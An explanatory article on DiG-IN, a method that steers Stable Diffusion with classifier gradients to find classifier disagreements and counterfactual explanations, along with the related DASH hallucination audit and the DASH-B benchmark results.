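# DiG-IN: using a diffusion model to investigate and compare image classifiers

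## What DiG-IN is and how it steers an image generator

DiG-IN (Diffusion Guidance for Investigating Networks) is a method for studying image classifiers, networks that assign a picture a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It gradually adjusts the inputs of a text-to-image generator until the generated picture brings out some behaviour of the classifier. Maximilian Augustin, Yannic Neuhaus and Matthias Hein (2023) of the University of Tübingen first posted *DiG-IN* in November 2023, and the conference version, *DiG-IN* (2024), appeared the following June at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

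An investigator can use DiG-IN to look for pictures on which two classifiers disagree, change a photograph until a classifier's prediction changes, or see what a single unit inside a network responds to. All three tasks use the same underlying method, but each has its own loss, the number that the search is designed to minimize.

### Errors that a test set misses

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled photographs that its developers kept out of training. The standard source of these photographs is ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. A good score is strong evidence of how the classifier handles similar photographs but much weaker evidence of how it handles others, because training and test pictures tend to come from the same sources and share the same coincidental patterns. If nearly every crab in both sets sits on sand, a classifier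 can score well on crabs by responding to the sand.

An investigator can check this by collecting images of crabs on grass or generating them from a text prompt, but must first suspect the problem. Augustin and colleagues are concerned that unexpected failures cast doubt on how reliably classifiers work in the wild. DiG-IN uses the classifier's responses to guide its search, so it can find errors on kinds of images that no dataset contains and that nobody thought to describe in a prompt.

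*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) later used the same sort of optimisation to find an odd error of this kind in a video classifier of human actions. It searched for clips that the classifier would label "kicking", but the resulting clips showed people stepping backwards, and nobody kicked. Many "kicking" videos in the training data show one person kicking while another moves back to dodge, and the classifier had learned to associate the dodge with the label. Its accuracy of 54.2% over 60 classes of action does not reveal this error.

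### Why the search cannot work on pixels

The confidence of a classifier $f$ in a class $y$ for an image $x$ is the probability $p_f(y\mid x)$ that it assigns to that class. Because the classifier is differentiable, software can compute the gradient of this confidence with respect to the image. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the confidence changes as that value increases.

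So the obvious way to find a picture with high confidence is to start from any image and keep moving its pixels along the gradient. This works, in the sense that the confidence goes up, often to nearly 1. The picture, though, looks much as it did before, with perhaps some faint static on top. Such an image is an adversarial example, an image whose small, meaningless changes make a classifier give a wrong answer. The simplest recipe for one, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

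$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_f(y\mid x)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. Each change is too small to see, but a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and the changes all push the confidence in the same direction, so their total effect can be large. The procedure doesn't favour changes that a person could name, like a longer beak or a different background. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how trying to explain a decision by searching for the smallest change that reverses it can end up producing this kind of attack.

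Numerical measures do not always reveal this problem. Wang and colleagues compared their generator-based method with projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the pixel attack, on a classifier of facial emotions. The attack changed the classifier's answer on every clip and left the clips almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.99 out of 1. The generator-based method changed the answer on 99% of the clips, with a similarity of 0.81. The attack scored higher on both measures, but its changes are noise, so an investigator learns nothing from them about what the classifier classifies as a sad face.

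### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

DiG-IN therefore leaves the pixels to a generator and changes only what goes into it. The generator is Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. An encoder compresses a photograph into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into a picture. In training, the latent $z_0$ of a real photograph gets mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$, in proportions that depend on a time step $t$:

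$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 as $t$ rises, so almost none of the photograph remains at the last step, $T$. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise in the mixture. Generation reverses the process, starting from pure noise $z_T$ and removing predicted noise step by step until it reaches a clean latent, which the decoder turns into a picture.

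Text comes in through another network, a text encoder, which converts the prompt into an array of numbers called the conditioning, $C$. The denoising network receives $C$ at every step, and certain layers inside it match regions of the picture with words of the prompt. Pictures made this way often follow the prompt too loosely. Stable Diffusion strengthens the effect with classifier-free guidance (which, as the name says, involves no classifier). At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with $C$ and once with the null-text token $\varnothing$, the encoding of an empty prompt. A formula then exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

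$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C) + w\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

What remains is a rule for getting from one step to the next, the sampler. Some samplers add fresh noise as they go. DiG-IN uses one called DDIM, which does not. DDIM takes $\hat\varepsilon$ as the noise, solves the mixing equation for the clean latent, and mixes that estimate with $\hat\varepsilon$ again at the next, lower noise level:

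$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\varepsilon$$

With DDIM, the only randomness is in the starting noise $z_T$, so the same $z_T$, conditioning and null-text token always produce the same picture. Each DDIM step and the decoder are differentiable, which makes the picture a differentiable function of those inputs. Gradients can therefore flow from the classifier back to them.

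Determinism also lets the investigator attribute any difference between the picture from the plain prompt and the picture at the end of the search to the search itself, because both pictures start from the same noise and the same words.

### The optimisation

Ordinary generation uses one $C$ and one $\varnothing$ for all the steps. DiG-IN makes a separate copy of each for every step and lets the copies change independently. Let $q$ stand for everything the search can adjust: the starting noise $z_T$, the conditionings $C_1,\dots,C_T$ and the null-text tokens $\varnothing_1,\dots,\varnothing_T$. With a loss $L$ that depends on the task, the general objective is

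$$\min_{q}\; L\big(\mathcal{D}(z_0(q))\big)$$

The inputs determine the clean latent $z_0$, the decoder turns $z_0$ into a picture, and the loss $L$ scores the picture. For example, the loss might fall as one classifier's confidence in a class rises and another's drops. The generator and classifier weights stay fixed throughout.

1. Draw $z_T$ at random, encode the prompt and the empty prompt, and copy both encodings for every time step.
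2. Run all the DDIM steps and decode the result into a picture.
3. Pass the picture through the classifier and compute the loss.
4. Send the gradient of the loss back through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step, to $z_T$ and to each $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$.
5. Update all of these with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step for each number separately, and go back to step 2.

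Step 4 is difficult because it needs a lot of memory. A backward pass normally uses the intermediate results of the forward computation. DDIM takes at least 20 steps to give a good picture, and the intermediate results of that many runs through Stable Diffusion's network do not fit in a graphics card's memory. DiG-IN therefore uses gradient checkpointing, which discards the intermediate results inside each step and computes them again when the backward pass reaches that step. The gradients are still exact, but computing them takes longer.

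To search for disagreements, Augustin and colleagues generate 512 by 512 pixel images with 25 denoising steps, a guidance strength of 3 and 15 rounds of optimisation. They optimise 51 arrays: the starting noise, 25 copies of the conditioning and 25 null-text tokens. The step size is 0.00025 for the noise and 0.025 for the conditioning and null-text tokens. The optimiser, Adam, changes each number by roughly the step size at each update. Over 15 updates, an entry of the starting noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, therefore shifts by about 0.004 at most, while an entry of the conditioning or a null-text token can shift by nearly 0.4.

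Most of the steering therefore probably happens through the encodings. However, *MIRA* (2025), which optimises a generator's noise for other kinds of score, shows that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce markedly different images under the same prompt.

DiG-IN gives the classifier 16 random crops of the generated image instead of the whole image. It adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.05) to each crop and averages the loss over all 16 before computing any gradient. This is called test-time augmentation.

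### What the search costs

Fifteen rounds of 25 denoising steps make 375 steps per image, while the same generator needs 25 for an ordinary picture. Each of the 375 steps also needs a backward pass, and checkpointing repeats the forward computation during that pass, so the total computation is more than 15 times that of an ordinary picture. Video takes far longer. Wang and colleagues report about two hours for one four-second clip on an 80 GB A100, a data-centre graphics card.

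Augustin and colleagues suggest replacing the generator with a distilled one, which other developers have trained to produce an image in one to eight steps. If the number of rounds stayed at 15, the total number of steps would drop to between 15 and 120. DASH, a later related search method, uses a one-step generator.

*You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full generation process but shortens the gradient computation. To adjust the starting noise, its method differentiates through only the first denoising step, which takes the noise as input, and treats the network's later predictions as constants. Computing one gradient through a latent diffusion model this way took 1.9 seconds and 10.3 GB of memory, compared with 17.1 seconds and 15.9 GB for AdjointDPM, which computes gradients through the whole chain. The timings do not include gradient checkpointing, so the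 savings for DiG-IN could be larger or smaller. DiG-IN also updates separate encodings at every step, while the simplest form of the shortcut adjusts only the starting noise.

Long chains of denoising steps also cause numerical trouble, because a gradient that passes through many steps can vanish or explode. Wang and colleagues dealt with vanishing gradients by starting their search with a single denoising step and working up to 15. Dou and colleagues found that the gradient grew sharply with the number of steps when they adjusted a generator's own weights. Gradients through DDIM are fairly stable because each step passes on a rescaled copy of the latent and adds a correction, which gives the gradient a direct path back. DiG-IN also clips its gradients at 0.05.

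### Whether the search stays on natural images

The design depends on the generator turning the classifier's gradient into meaningful changes, whereas searching over pixels directly would produce static. Augustin and colleagues found that the generator usually does this. Their explanation starts from earlier work that used diffusion models to clean up adversarial examples. Adding noise to the image and letting the model remove it tends to remove the adversarial pattern too. A diffusion model followed by an ordinary classifier is therefore harder to fool than the classifier alone, and classifiers that are hard to fool tend to have gradients that point towards changes people can recognise.

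The crops also help, as Augustin and colleagues show with a photograph of a house finch and the gradient of a classifier's confidence in "gold finch". Without crops, the gradient is scattered noise and is not focused on the bird. Averaging over 32 crops concentrates it on the bird, and adding a small amount of noise sharpens it further. Ten times as much noise makes it too coarse to use.

All this makes adversarial examples less likely but doesn't rule them out. DiG-IN differentiates through the generator, so in principle it can find any adversarial pattern the generator can produce. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier's response has misleading local bumps even among natural-looking images. A search through a diffusion model can therefore still end in a small change that flips the classifier's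 answer without explaining it.

Dou and colleagues produced such changes on purpose. They took 1,179 generated pictures from 13 ImageNet classes and shifted the starting noise by no more than 0.1 per entry to make a standard classifier misclassify them. The two methods that backpropagate through the full chain succeeded on about 52% of the pictures and the shortcut on 96%, with only minor visible changes. These percentages are not failure rates for DiG-IN, because Dou and colleagues were looking for adversarial examples and used a different generator. But they show that the generator alone is not enough protection. They also make the shortcut look less attractive for this purpose than its speed suggests, because whatever makes the search more effective may also make it more effective at fooling the classifier.

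The search can also go wrong in the other direction, changing the image so much that it no longer looks like a photograph. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, optimised a diffusion model's noise for scores such as darkness or aesthetic appeal. Some of the resulting pictures scored very well but were unlike anything the generator had learned to produce, so they added a penalty that grows as the noise becomes less like a typical random draw. *MIRA* reports the same failure, in the form of garish contrast and oversaturated colour. It rejects a penalty on the noise as insufficient, because two nearby noises can give very different pictures, and instead constrains the distribution of the images.

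DiG-IN's basic procedure has no penalty of either sort. Its short search and sensible starting picture probably protect it, but both depend on the settings. Someone who ran it for 200 rounds to raise the confidence further would have less reason to trust the result.

### What the method needs

DiG-IN works with any differentiable classifier, whatever its architecture or training, but the investigator needs access to the classifier's gradients. In practice this means having the weights, so DiG-IN can't be used on an online service that returns only a label.

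Some methods search without gradients, but they need to generate many images. Tang and colleagues estimate the gradient from the scores of many trial images. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) generates batches of candidates, keeps the best, and draws the next batch from around them. It varies only the coarse patterns in the starting noise because the fine ones have little effect on the picture. By default, it generates 200 complete images at 50 steps each, or 10,000 denoising steps for one result. Scoring the candidates with a four-step generator cut the running time by about 85%. These experiments scored images on qualities like beauty and fit to the prompt, so it is unclear how well such a search would work with a classifier's confidence as the score.

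The search can find classifier errors only on images that Stable Diffusion can produce, and its output does not show which kinds of images are missing. Augustin and colleagues write that they did not encounter this problem in their evaluations, but they would probably have noticed it only if they already knew about an error and saw the search miss it.

Stable Diffusion's biases also affect what appears in the images. Wang and colleagues object that when DiG-IN changes a photograph to another class, it puts the new class's name in the prompt, so the result reflects what the generator has learned about that word as well as what the classifier responds to. They instead used one fixed, neutral prompt for each dataset, but had to fine-tune their generator on videos like those the classifier handles.

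The method depends on the class name in the prompt, so it can fail when the generator doesn't understand that name. Stable Diffusion, for example, does not associate "Clumber", a breed of spaniel, with dogs. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel into a Clumber, the generator first produced a picture of a person. The optimisation recovered the photograph's background but not the dog, and the classifier's confidence in "Clumber" never exceeded 0.03.

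## Finding images on which two classifiers disagree

A generated picture has no label, so a search for a classifier's mistakes needs some other sign that an answer is wrong. Augustin and colleagues use a second classifier for this. The investigator chooses a class $y$ and two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and DiG-IN searches for a picture $x$ that $f$ confidently assigns to the class and $g$ does not. The loss is the second classifier's confidence minus the first's:

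$$L(x)=p_g(y\mid x)-p_f(y\mid x)$$

Minimising this loss maximises the difference $p_f-p_g$, which can range from −1 to 1. The search starts from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a [class name]" and runs for the usual 15 rounds. The investigator then examines the result, guesses what kind of picture the classifiers disagree on, and looks for real photographs of that kind to test the guess.

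Maximising $p_f$ alone would mostly produce typical images of the class, which reveal little. These images score close to zero on the difference because $g$ recognises them too. But a mistake that both classifiers make also scores close to zero, so the search will tend to miss it.

For the class "wooden spoon", let $f$ be a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which picks the class whose written name best matches the picture, and let $g$ be ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Stable Diffusion's first picture gets a confidence of 0.99 from CLIP and 0.93 from ConvNeXt, a difference of 0.06. After the search, the confidences are 0.98 and 0.00, and the picture shows a spoon on a wooden table. The difference grew because ConvNeXt no longer recognises the class, while CLIP's confidence hardly changed. The confidences alone don't show which classifier is wrong,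 so a person has to look at the picture and notice that the table is wooden and the spoon is not.

### A known difference: robust and standard classifiers

Augustin and colleagues tried the search on a difference that other researchers had already documented. Adversarially robust classifiers tend to rely more on an object's shape and less on its surface texture than standard classifiers do, a tendency called shape bias. The comparison used a standard version and an adversarially trained version of ViT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to each other).

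For one generated image of a head cabbage, the search raised the robust classifier's confidence from 0.57 to 0.82 and lowered the standard classifier's from 0.95 to 0.00. The cabbage kept its outline but lost most of its texture, so it looked like a smooth cartoon. The search had a similar effect on two pictures each of cabbages, koalas, brown bears and dugongs. On all eight, the robust classifier ended with a confidence of at least 0.66 and the standard one with at most 0.06. One dugong picture had started at 0.01 for both classifiers, so the search can succeed even when neither classifier recognises the initial image.

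When the standard version's confidence was instead raised and the robust version's lowered, the pictures gained texture and their shapes changed visibly. For the cabbage picture, the standard version's confidence reached 0.96 and the robust version's reached 0.00.

The search changed the surface of the object, although the objective has no term for texture or shape and the search could have changed the background, lighting or viewing angle. That makes this a good positive control, but eight pictures from four classes aren't enough to measure how strong the bias is. The classifier with the low confidence is wrong here, because a person would still call the cartoon a cabbage.

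### Class names that CLIP takes apart

The comparison between CLIP and ConvNeXt-B produced errors that Augustin and colleagues present as new. They follow from how a zero-shot classifier works. CLIP consists of an image encoder $u$ and a text encoder $v$, which learn from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, the user encodes the name of every class and compares each with the picture by cosine similarity. A softmax with a scale factor $s$ turns the similarities into confidences:

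$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(u(x),v(y))\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(s\cos(u(x),v(k))\big)}$$

ConvNeXt learned "wooden spoon" from photographs of wooden spoons. The zero-shot CLIP classifier uses only the name, and an image can match both words without showing a wooden spoon. Augustin and colleagues found this problem with four compound names. Each pair of numbers below gives CLIP's confidence followed by ConvNeXt's.

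| Class | First picture, before → after | Second picture, before → after | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | 1.00 / 0.51 → 1.00 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.76 → 1.00 / 0.00 | Waffles |
| Steel arch bridge | 0.71 / 0.01 → 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.00 → 1.00 / 0.00 | Stone arch bridges |
| Wooden spoon | 0.99 / 0.93 → 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.85 → 0.92 / 0.04 | Spoons on wooden tables |
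| Space bar | 0.09 / 0.01 → 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 → 0.99 / 0.00 | The words "space bar" in front of outer space |

For the waffle irons, the search only had to find an image that ConvNeXt would reject, because CLIP's confidence was already very high. For the space bars, however, neither classifier recognised the first pictures, and the search raised CLIP's confidence from almost 0 to almost 1.

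The bridges are the weakest example of the method's usefulness, because the two classifiers already disagreed about them before the search began. Running both classifiers on images that Stable Diffusion generated from the plain prompt would have revealed the problem. A plausible reason is that Stable Diffusion's text encoder is also a CLIP model, so the generator may interpret the bridge's name as loosely as the CLIP classifier does and draw some other arch bridge from the start.

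Replacing ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer, ViT-B, gave largely the same errors. Seven of the eight runs ended with a difference in confidence above 0.9. In the eighth, for the class "wooden spoon", CLIP's confidence reached only 0.26, and the ViT's was 0.07. Augustin and colleagues attribute the general agreement to how broadly CLIP applies these class labels. For example, it labels so many images unlike ImageNet's as "waffle iron" that most classifiers trained on ImageNet would not put them in that class.

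### Checking the errors on real photographs

CLIP might misclassify a generated image because of a faint pattern that the search added, rather than because of the waffle. Real photographs contain no such pattern, so Augustin and colleagues looked for matching photographs in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, with queries such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table".

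For the bridges and the spoons, Augustin and colleagues found many photographs with the same error. The waffles were less clear, because ConvNeXt also gave some real waffles a high "waffle iron" confidence. They suspect that waffles and waffle irons often appear together in ImageNet's training photographs. If so, both classifiers have a version of the same fault, and the search could only show how those versions differ. For the space bar, the query "an image of a bar in space" returned few suitable images, so although CLIP makes this error, hardly anyone will run into it.

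The retrieval tool ranks images by CLIP similarity, so the photographs it returns may be the ones that a CLIP classifier most readily gets wrong. Retrieval can show that an error occurs on real photographs, but the share of search results with that error would be a poor estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The estimate for the bridge error is better because it comes from ImageNet's validation photographs, which were collected without regard to CLIP. ImageNet has a separate class, "viaduct", that covers stone arch bridges, and CLIP labels 14% of the viaducts in the validation set as steel arch bridges. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so 14% is seven photographs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 26%. Augustin and colleagues then altered some of the misclassified photographs until CLIP called them viaducts, which suggested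 that the shape of the arch matters.

The paper gives no comparable rate for the other errors. Each comparison shows two pictures for each of four classes, which Augustin and colleagues selected from ImageNet's 1,000. These examples show that compound names can cause errors in a zero-shot classifier, but they don't establish what fraction of compound names do.

### Two standard classifiers with different architectures

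ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B differ less from each other than either does from CLIP, so the images on which they disagree are harder to summarize. For "goblet", the search found images of empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt-B classifies as "goblet" and ViT-B classifies as "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong because the images contain no object from any ImageNet class. A test set would not reveal these errors, since every ImageNet photograph belongs to some class.

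For "vase", the ViT is more confident on realistic pictures without blossoms, while ConvNeXt is more confident on paintings with prominent blossoms. Only ConvNeXt assigns high confidence to colourful shower curtains, and only the ViT does so for grey ones. For "tabby", only the ViT is confident on a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes, and only ConvNeXt is confident on a more distant view without visible eyes.

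These descriptions cover a few pictures, and the pictures in each pair differ in several ways at once. The vase pictures differ in both style and flowers, so it isn't clear whether the classifiers respond to the style or the flowers. Photographing one vase with and without flowers, or generating controlled pairs, could test this, but the disagreement search doesn't include that step.

The search can also fail to produce a clear disagreement. One goblet run that tried to raise the ViT's confidence and lower ConvNeXt's left them unchanged at 0.86 and 0.68. The other moved them from 0.96 and 0.93 to 0.99 and 0.81, which is a small disagreement. In the reverse direction, the same two starting images reached 0.07 for the ViT and 0.90 for ConvNeXt, and 0.14 and 0.50. ConvNeXt may accept nearly everything that the ViT accepts as a goblet, but a short search from two starting images could easily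 miss an exception, so a failed run is weak evidence that the classifiers agree.

### DASH: the same idea as an automatic audit

All of this requires a person to inspect each picture, name the pattern and look for photographs, which is manageable for a dozen classes but impractical for hundreds. *DASH* (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations), by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, automated the procedure and applied it to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. It was presented in October 2025 at ICCV, a computer vision conference.

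DASH looks for object hallucinations, where the model answers that an object is in the picture when it isn't. It asks the model whether a given object is visible and allows only "yes" or "no". DASH replaces the second classifier with an object detector, which locates named objects in a picture. The loss falls as the model's probability of "yes" rises and as the detector's confidence that the object is present drops. Unlike with two classifiers, the roles are fixed, because the detector is a proxy for the truth.

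For each object, DASH works through four stages:

1. It optimises generated pictures under this loss, using a one-step generator.
2. It uses these pictures as queries to retrieve similar real images from ReLAION-5B, a cleaned-up release of LAION-5B, and keeps an image only if the model answers "yes" and the detector finds no such object.
3. It uses the images that passed as new queries, to find more of the same kind.
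4. It groups the results into clusters of similar images.

The generated pictures are used only to find real ones. This removes much of the concern about adversarial patterns, because a pattern that works only in a generated picture won't help a real photograph pass the test in stage 2. A cluster is also better evidence than a single picture, because a model that wrongly detects an object in dozens of similar photographs is probably making a systematic mistake.

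Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on three models, PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, for 380 objects. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images, an average of around 50 per cluster.

They also built a version without image optimisation, in which a language model writes text queries for pictures likely to cause a hallucination. This allows a comparison, missing from the disagreement experiments, between following a gradient and describing the errors in advance. For PaliGemma, the optimised pictures led to 221,700 images, more than twice the 99,300 from the text queries, though the text queries did well for a method that needs no gradients.

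The counts depend on the detector. If it misses an object that is in the image, DASH records a correct "yes" as a hallucination. People who checked a sample of the images found the object in 5.2% and judged another 7.8% ambiguous. The remaining 87% were clear errors, so the images are good enough for finding patterns but too noisy for a benchmark without further checking by hand.

### DASH-B and the scores so far

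Augustin and colleagues used the results to make a benchmark, DASH-B, with 2,682 images and 70 objects. Half of the images contain the object in question, and the other half, which came from the DASH search, don't. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore score 50%.

The errors carry over to models that DASH never searched. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, wrongly answered "yes" on 23% of the images without the object, and it was the best of the 18 models on the 2025 leaderboard, with an overall accuracy of 86.3%. InternVL2.5-78B, a much larger open model than PaliGemma, was wrong on about half of the images without the object. All 18 models recognised the object at least 90% of the time when it was present. They make more mistakes when the object is absent, and a test made mostly of images that contain it would hide those mistakes.

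Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on images that DASH had found for it, and its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. However, the leaderboard lists the original PaliGemma-3B at 62.0%, so we can be more confident that fine-tuning helped than about how much it helped.

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used DASH-B as one of several tests of hallucination, reports newer scores of 79.0% for OmniLMM-12B, 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 58.0% for LLaVA-1.6-7B (also called LLaVA-NeXT). All three are below GPT-4o mini's earlier score. The 2025 leaderboard lists three versions of LLaVA-1.6, with scores of 53.7%, 61.7% and 65.2%, so the two sets of results aren't perfectly comparable, and differences of a few points between them mean little. Neither set includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so little can be concluded about those models from these scores.

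The newer results show how much an older test can miss. On POPE, which also tests whether models can tell if a single object is present, LLaVA-1.6 scores 88.2% and OmniLMM 88.0%, but their DASH-B scores differ by 21 points. Part of that gap may come from how DASH-B was made, because LLaVA-NeXT was one of the models whose errors DASH was designed to collect. DASH-B is a fairer test of models outside that group.

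Larger models don't always score better. Wizwand's *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists InternVL-3.5 at 68.3% with 8 billion parameters but 55.8% with 14 billion, and the lower score is barely better than always answering "yes". Training meant to reduce hallucination in general has mixed effects. Xiao and colleagues found that RLAIF-V greatly improved OmniLMM on HaloQuest, a test with free-form answers, but lowered its DASH-B accuracy from 79.0% to 76.3%. Their own training method, which uses pairs of true and subtly false descriptions, left LLaVA-1.6 slightly worse at 57.4%, while Wizwand lists gains of about six points for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5 and two for Qwen2.5-VL.

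DASH also uses only the simplest kind of question. Xiao and colleagues asked the 14-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5 questions about pictures that contained one false detail, and gradually added true details to the questions. On one of their two image sets, the model correctly answered "no" about 80% of the time when the question mentioned a single absent object, but only about 20% of the time when the false detail appeared among several true objects, attributes and relations.

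## Changing a photograph until the classifier changes its answer

To explain why a classifier gave a particular photograph its label, DiG-IN starts from that photograph instead of the noise used in the disagreement search. It changes the photograph until the classifier assigns it to another class, which the investigator chooses. The result is called a visual counterfactual explanation (VCE). If a classifier labels a photograph "Walker hound", a VCE for "Redbone", another breed of hound, shows how the dog would have to look to get that label instead.

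A VCE must get the target label from the classifier, look like a real photograph, and differ from the original as little as possible. Meeting any two of these requirements is easy. An adversarial example gets the target label and stays very close to the original, but its changes are noise. A new picture of a Redbone is realistic and gets the target label, but it is unrelated to the original photograph.

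### DVCE and its second classifier

DiG-IN was designed to improve on DVCE, which Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. DVCE adds noise to the photograph until it is halfway to pure noise, then removes the noise step by step. At each step it adjusts the image to raise the classifier's confidence in the target class and to bring the pixels closer to the original.

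With an ordinary classifier, this produces something close to an adversarial example. A Swin transformer's confidence in "weevil" for a photograph of a ladybug rose to 0.99 without any meaningful change to the insect. DVCE therefore uses a second, adversarially robust classifier, whose gradients point towards changes that people can recognise. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ the gradient of the robust one. DVCE projects $w$ onto a cone of angle $\alpha=30°$ around $v$. If $w$ already lies inside the cone, it stays as it is. Otherwise the projection lies along the edge of the cone, in the direction

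$$u=\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}+\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. Since $u$ is only 30° away from $v$, a small step along it still raises the confidence of the classifier under study.

DVCE therefore works only where there is a robust classifier for the same classes and a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) also objects that the robust classifier helps shape DVCE's pictures, which makes them harder to interpret. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. Over 100 images, the gradients from the two classifiers were more than 60° apart in about 97.7% of pairs, so DVCE was almost always mixing in the robust classifier's gradient.

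When the two classifiers' gradients are perpendicular, the formula gives a weight of 0.87 to the classifier under study and 0.5 to the robust one. The studied classifier's contribution is larger but mostly noise with little visible effect, so the robust classifier probably accounts for most of what a person sees. When Farid and colleagues ran DVCE with the robust classifier alone, the pictures hardly changed.

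Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a harsher test by applying DVCE to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The random network never assigned the resulting pictures to the target class, but five other classifiers each did so for 14% to 23% of them. Those figures fell to 4% or less without the cone projection, so the features of the new class had come from the robust classifier.

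DVCE needs the robust classifier to make meaningful changes, but including it makes it hard to tell which classifier's decision the changes explain. When Väth and colleagues removed the robust classifier for ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt still assigned 83% of the pictures to the target class, but the other trained classifiers agreed on only 1% to 20% of the pictures, down from 28% to 54%. Most of the pictures had become adversarial examples.

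### From a photograph to a UVCE

DiG-IN uses neither a robust classifier nor a generator trained on the dataset. Augustin and colleagues call its results universal visual counterfactual explanations (UVCEs). Most of the work goes into finding a good starting point, because the search is short and can easily get stuck.

1. Caption the photograph. OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model, extends "an image of a [class name]" with a description of the background. Without this description, words from the class name can become linked to parts of the background, and the next step reproduces the photograph less accurately.
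2. Find inputs that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph. Running DDIM backwards gives a starting noise, but generating from that noise often produces a different picture. Null-Text inversion corrects this by adjusting the null-text token at each step until the output matches.
3. Swap the class name in the caption, for example by replacing "dog" with "cat" where the photograph shows a dog on a beach. The new word alone would also rearrange the beach. DiG-IN therefore stores the cross-attention maps of the original, which record how strongly each region responds to each word, and reuses them with the new caption to keep the layout. This technique is a modified form of Prompt-to-Prompt, an image-editing method.
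4. Outline the object. DiG-IN averages the stored maps for the original class name, samples five points from the region where they are strong, and passes these points to HQ-SAM, a segmentation model. HQ-SAM returns a mask of the object, which keeps the next step from penalising changes in the wrong place.
5. Optimise the starting noise, the conditioning and the null-text tokens for 20 rounds of 20 denoising steps.

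The loss in the last step combines the classifier's confidence with a penalty on changes to the background:

$$L=-\log p_f(y\mid x)+d(z_0,\hat x)$$

$$d(z_0,\hat x)=w_{\text{VAE}}\big\|(1-S_{\text{VAE}})\odot(z_0-\mathcal{E}(\hat x))\big\|_2^2+w_{\text{PX}}\big\|(1-S_{\text{PX}})\odot(x-\hat x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat x$ is the original photograph, $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder, $x=\mathcal{D}(z_0)$ is the new picture, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The latent mask $S_{\text{VAE}}$ and the pixel mask $S_{\text{PX}}$ are close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to the background. Its weights are 25 for the latent and 250 for the pixels.

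An ordinary distance over the whole image would depend on the size of the object. If its weight were low enough to let a car that fills the frame change colour, the whole scene around a small bird could change too. With the mask, Augustin and colleagues could use the same settings for every photograph, classifier and dataset, including collections of birds, food and cars for which DVCE has neither of the models it needs.

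The logarithm makes the pull towards the target class strongest at the start. Doubling the confidence from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss as much as doubling it from 0.5 to 1. Once the confidence is close to 1, raising it further can barely lower the loss, so the background penalty matters more.

The loss limits changes to the background but not to the object. A UVCE can therefore alter a dog's coat, ears and build together, even if changing the coat alone would have changed the label. Keeping changes to the object small depends on the starting picture and the short search.

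Swapping the prompt isn't enough on its own. In the hound example, the swap kept the layout of the photograph, but the classifier's confidence in "Redbone" was 0.00. The optimisation then added the missing features and raised the confidence to 0.99. In the example of turning a head cabbage into a cauliflower, the swap blurred the fingers in the picture and didn't produce a proper cauliflower. The classifier's confidence in "cauliflower" was 0.02 after the swap and 0.99 after the optimisation.

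### What people thought of the pictures

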